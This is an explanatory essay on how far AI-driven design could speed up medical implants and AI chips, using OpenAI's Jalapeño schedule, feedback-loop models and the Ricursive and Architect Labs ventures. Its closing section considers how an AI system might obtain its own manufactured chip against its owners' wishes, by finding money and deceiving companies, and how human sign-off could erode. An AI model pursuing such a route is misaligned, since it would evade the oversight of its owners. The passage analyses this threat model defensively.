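However, the dish lacks most of what makes the body difficult to work in. It has no blood vessels for an electrode to tear and no pulse or breathing to rub the electrode against the tissue. Its cells are also arranged differently from those in a brain or nerve, so a pattern that selects one group of cells in the dish may not do so in a patient. Researchers could use cultures to discard bad designs early, then check whether the designs that did well also do well in animals.

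### Why a new implant takes years

Animal studies of a new implant last weeks or months, while a permanent implant has to last for years. BISC's 64 days in a monkey are about 3.5% of the five-year minimum that packaging for a long-term implant should survive. Engineers can speed up part of the test by soaking the device in hot salt water. A common rule of thumb is that ageing doubles in speed for every 10°C increase, so at 67°C, 30 degrees above body temperature, five years of ageing would take seven and a half months. This can reveal a leaking seal, but it can't show how immune cells and scar tissue would affect the implant.

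Publication adds to the delay. BISC's team had a paper on its animal recordings, *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (2024), by May 2024. The journal version appeared 19 months later, in December 2025.

Experiments with few subjects are less informative. If three rats given one coating develop less scar tissue than three given another, the difference may come from the rats or the surgery rather than the coating. By contrast, a chip designer can run the same test on the same circuit a thousand times and get the same result.

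Regulators then require evidence in stages. In the United States, the rules give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days to respond to an application to begin a human trial of a high-risk device, and 180 days to review an application to sell it. The 180-day period can be paused while the company answers questions. These reviews are short compared with the studies between them. A first trial usually involves only a handful of people, and a larger one must follow participants long enough for problems to appear. In ADAPT-PD, follow-up alone took about ten months, and the participants already had stimulators in place.

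*Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* notes that brain–computer interface research still relies mainly on arrays such as the Utah array, which is more than 20 years old, even though their wiring makes it hard to add channels. One reason such old hardware stays in use is that researchers know how it behaves in a human brain after several years, which they can't yet know about a new design.

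Designing an implant faster saves little time overall. If an implant takes six months to design, six months to make and five years to follow in patients, using AI to cut the design work to a week would shorten the whole process from six years to about five and a half. Software can improve much faster than the device, because a doctor can load a new decoder or stimulation rule into an implant that is already in place.

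## How far faster design could speed up AI's own hardware

Faster design shortens development by a larger share for an AI processor than for an implant, because the processor doesn't need five years of follow-up in patients. But after the layout is finished, the chip still has to be manufactured and tested for months before it can run a model in a data centre. OpenAI's dates for Jalapeño give a rough limit on how much time faster design can save.

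### A limit from Jalapeño's schedule

OpenAI took nine months to get from the first RTL to tape-out, and the first chips arrived six months later, in May 2026. OpenAI planned to start using them by the end of the year, about seven months after that, once it had qualified the chip for production and improved the software. The whole sequence takes 22 months. If AI made design *s* times faster and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be:

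speed-up = 22 / (9/s + 13)

Design that is three times faster gives an overall speedup of 22/16, or about 1.4. Instant design gives 22/13, or about 1.7. Once one step is fast, the remaining steps take up nearly all the time, a pattern computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

The result depends on the start and end dates chosen. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of that year.

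| Period | Design | Everything else | Gain if design is 3 times faster | Gain if design is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to planned first use | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| First hiring to planned first use | 16 months | 13 months | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| First RTL to most of the chips | 9 months | 25 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |

OpenAI has probably already saved some of the time that faster design could save. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, a chip of this kind usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out. Adding the same 13 months gives a total of 37 to 49 months. OpenAI took 29 months from first hiring, though AI was only one of several reasons for the difference.

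New chips can also come out more often than every 22 months, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI, for example, began work on the second and third Jalapeño before it put the first into service. But engineers then design each chip before learning much from running the previous one. The limit applies in full only if each design has to wait for the previous chip.

### When the first chip has faults

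The schedule above assumes that the first manufactured version is good enough to use, which is unusual. In a 2024 study by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only about 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, down from 24% two years earlier. The rest needed at least one more manufacturing run, but their first chips weren't necessarily useless. OpenAI revised Jalapeño even though its first version worked.

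Suppose a second run adds six months, bringing the total to 28. Instant design would then cut the total to 19 months, a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. Avoiding the second run would save two-thirds as much time as making design instant. Some corrections change only the metal layers and take less time, but the comparison still shows how much verification matters. Making design three times faster would also save six months, so a team would gain nothing if hurrying led to one extra run.

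Agents are still weaker at verification than at writing circuits, so faster RTL could simply move the delay into verification or the factory.

### Factories, memory and power

A company that finishes a chip design sooner may still have to wait for factory capacity and memory. Jalapeño, for example, needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process and HBM4, a new type of high-bandwidth memory that NVIDIA and AMD also use. Jalapeño's HBM4 probably comes from Samsung.

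Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI as short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. Connecting a site to the grid takes much longer than adding processors, so some operators install their own gas turbines. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Broadcom aim to finish installing their planned 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Local opposition can also stop a site. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

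A power shortage makes the quality of a chip's design more important. If a data centre can't get more electricity, a chip that does 25% more work per watt, as OpenAI reports for the revised Jalapeño, lets the centre do 25% more work. Once the site is using all its available power, getting a chip three months earlier doesn't increase its output unless the chip is also more efficient.

### What the limit leaves out

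AI might also produce better chips, which the schedule doesn't account for. In a research roadmap, Chen and Puri (2026) set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years by designing AI and hardware together. To reach that goal with a new generation every 22 months, or about 5.5 generations in ten years, each would have to be 3.5 times as efficient as the last. With one every 13 months, there would be about nine, and each would have to be 2.1 times as efficient as the last.

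Both figures are far above the 10% area savings that AI found in Jalapeño's matrix unit. Part of the gain could come from software, since the goal covers the whole system. But shorter generations would probably bring smaller improvements, because factories introduce new manufacturing processes on their own schedule.

Cheaper design could also let companies make more kinds of chip at once. Frostbite's simulated results varied widely from program to program, so matching a chip to its work can help a lot. But each extra kind of chip needs its own manufacturing run and software, and demand may change before it arrives. OpenAI considered using different chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer, but chose one chip for both because the balance between the two tasks keeps changing.

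AI can also help with the 13 months after tape-out. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers, working with AI models, got three language models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño. The team also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, which helps it test software before running it on the hardware. If AI made design three times faster and halved the time after tape-out, the total would fall to 9.5 months, a speed-up of 2.3 times. Manufacturing time would be the hardest part to halve, since wafers must go through a long series of physical steps.

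### Feedback through software, chip technology and factories

A speed-up of 1.7 could still matter a great deal if it compounded, with each chip running better models that then designed a better chip. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate this kind of feedback into three loops. Their estimates assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the loop:

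| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | Training a new model (months) | About 50% | 10¹² to 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, manufacturing processes and factory machines | Changing factories and making a stock of new chips (many months) | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
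| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build and run factories | Building factories (years) | About 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy available on Earth |

If AI systems design the chips they run on, progress accelerates only when each round of research improves the chips by a larger factor than the work needed for the next round grows. Suppose chips run the AI researchers, and doubling all the research ever done takes 12 months. If that doubling makes chips four times as good, the effective workforce also grows fourfold. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes only 12 × 2/4 = 6 months. If the first doubling makes chips only 1.4 times as good, the next takes about 17 months, and progress slows.

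Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of total research on computing hardware has historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Hardware therefore passes the test more easily, even though each round takes longer.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware figure overstates what AI alone could do, because it includes spending on laboratories and machines as well as thinking. Wafer experiments are expensive, and more AI researchers would need more of them. The 65% is also a judgement that assumes AI does all the intellectual work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Optimizing Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits is a very small part of that work. The estimates also leave out regulation and conflict.

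Chip design is one of the faster parts of the hardware loop. Davidson and colleagues say that factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. They expect AI to automate software research first, partly because AI companies have their own data on it and can test the results quickly. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and further progress then depends on chips and factories. Faster chip design would be most valuable in that case.

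### Whether the software loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar condition using data from AI companies. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing:

(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (AI gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to that index. To sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must more than double the amount of research done, which is about 15% more research per point.

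The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive at a time when its models had gained 16 points since early 2025:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research by only about half, so progress would slow without more people or computing power. Reaching 15% per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

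Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. The evidence therefore suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but it doesn't rule out one starting soon.

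This calculation holds computing power fixed and does not include AI that designs chips, which Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work. Their sceptical arguments nevertheless make hardware look more important. Better algorithms may pay off only when companies also have more computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(algorithms, computing power) × computing power

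With computing power at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until more chips arrive. If real progress works even partly like this, the delays in Jalapeño's schedule also slow the software loop.

Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better models earn more, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. OpenAI described almost exactly this cycle when it announced Jalapeño. The cycle works even if people design every chip, so fast growth in computing power isn't evidence that AI is improving its own hardware.

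*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. The nine-month design of Jalapeño is consistent with a number above or below 1.

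### Ricursive's plan and Redwood's experiment

AlphaChip's creators, Goldie and Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence so that AI models could design chips, which would then train more advanced models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Goldie argued that chip design, which takes years, was holding back the whole field. The company raised $35 million at launch and another $300 million less than two months later, at a valuation of $4 billion. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) lists NVIDIA's venture capital arm among its investors and says that the ultimate aim is for AI "to design its own silicon substrate".

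The company's first targets are narrower than that. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that Ricursive wants to speed up the work from logic synthesis to final sign-off, after the architecture, RTL and verification are complete. If verification took its usual 60–70% of Jalapeño's schedule, all the other design work took at most 3.6 of the nine months, and doing it instantly would shorten the 22 months by a factor of only 1.2. Ricursive would also need to automate earlier stages to have the effect it describes.

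Ricursive's investors were betting mainly on its founders. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted in January 2026 that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks. The founders' record rests mainly on AlphaChip, whose advantage over conventional software is still disputed.

Ricursive Intelligence has since released a language model, described in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The company says the model cost $32 million in total to develop and that a variant runs its chip-design platform. It reports a score of 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, but no results for chip design. It chose the model's structure to run well on NVIDIA's hardware, so here people fitted the model to an existing chip.

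The most striking number in the announcement is for software: in tests on smaller models, Ricursive's training method matched a public baseline on code while using up to 16 times less computing power. Part of the gain came from putting more code in the training data, so it would probably be smaller on other subjects. Still, the result shows why Davidson and colleagues expect software to come first, since Ricursive could test each change by training a small model, without waiting for a factory.

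Architect Labs has come closer to demonstrating the loop, on a very small scale. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, the company ran Qwen3, an open language model, on its Redwood accelerator and connected the model to its design system. The system used Qwen3 to look for improvements to the operations Redwood performed to run the model. It found several, in both the circuit's timing and the kernels. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement.

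The description is accurate in a narrow sense, since a model did help improve the hardware it was running on. But Qwen3 would have made the same suggestions on any other chip. The gains would compound only if a better Redwood made Qwen3 a better designer, and the account contains no evidence of that. A faster chip would let the model write more suggestions per hour, which is useful only if the suggestions are good. Redwood ran the smallest Qwen3 model at 12.1 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token analysis would take about 14 minutes. The account also omits the size of the improvements.

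The experiment does show one way to test a design without manufacturing a new chip. Redwood runs on an FPGA, and Architect Labs can load a changed design in less than 48 hours. An AI system with access to its own FPGA could therefore test new hardware for itself many times a month. FPGAs are slower and less efficient than custom chips, so they are useful for developing AI hardware but poorly suited to running the largest models.

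### What a system would need to shape its own hardware

An AI system that chose and obtained a manufactured chip for itself would need much more than a good design. People and companies control every other requirement today:

| Requirement | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| A goal | Managers and engineers, who decide what the chip is for |
| Money | Company executives and investors |
| Acceptance by a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) | TSMC, Samsung and a few others, often working through a partner such as Broadcom |
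| Verification and sign-off | The company's engineers, using software licensed from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens |
| Installation | Companies that build the racks, data-centre operators and electricity suppliers |

Even Frostbite's agents began with programs that people had chosen. ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* says that developing an advanced chip costs tens or hundreds of millions of euros, and that even an AI designer would depend on commercial design tools and the foundry's own process data. A foundry can refuse to supply that data, or give its production capacity to another customer.

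The goal and the money are the easiest of these controls for people to hand over, and doing so would require no new technology. A company could give an agent a budget and permission to order chips. A foundry checks whether a layout meets its manufacturing rules and whether the customer can pay, but it doesn't need to know whether a person or a program drew the layout.

Human sign-off could weaken even if nobody decides to drop it. Review by engineers is already the main bottleneck at Verkor, and a company competing on speed might keep the approval step but give its engineers too little time to understand what they approve. Formal proofs would help, as long as people still read and understood the claims being proved.

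An AI system would find it much harder to obtain its own chip against its owners' wishes. It would have to find the money and deceive several companies for more than a year, because 13 of Jalapeño's 22 months came after the design was finished. Someone would then have to install the chips and supply them with power. The delays that slow the hardware loop also give people time to notice and stop the attempt. Renting existing chips would be far easier, so custom hardware is probably not the most urgent thing to guard.

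Opinions differ on how long people will keep these roles. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* says the founders expect a "designless" industry, in which any company can order a custom chip without employing chip designers. Sequoia led Ricursive's first funding round, so it has an interest in that future. Architect Labs also uses the word "designless." Both companies' plans would replace chip designers, but customers would still decide what their chips should do.

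Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He meant AI models, which can run on hardware that people have already installed. Davidson and colleagues consider a world in which robots also build the factories, but they still assume that the owners of the chips, algorithms and factories remain in control. They think power would be most concentrated if software alone drove the acceleration. If progress also depended on new chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some control over its pace.

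Others expect slower change. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median of 8%. ETN has doubts about Architect Labs in particular, because the company had not made clear where in its process people still make the decisive choices. People wrote Redwood's specification, which has since answered part of that question for one design.
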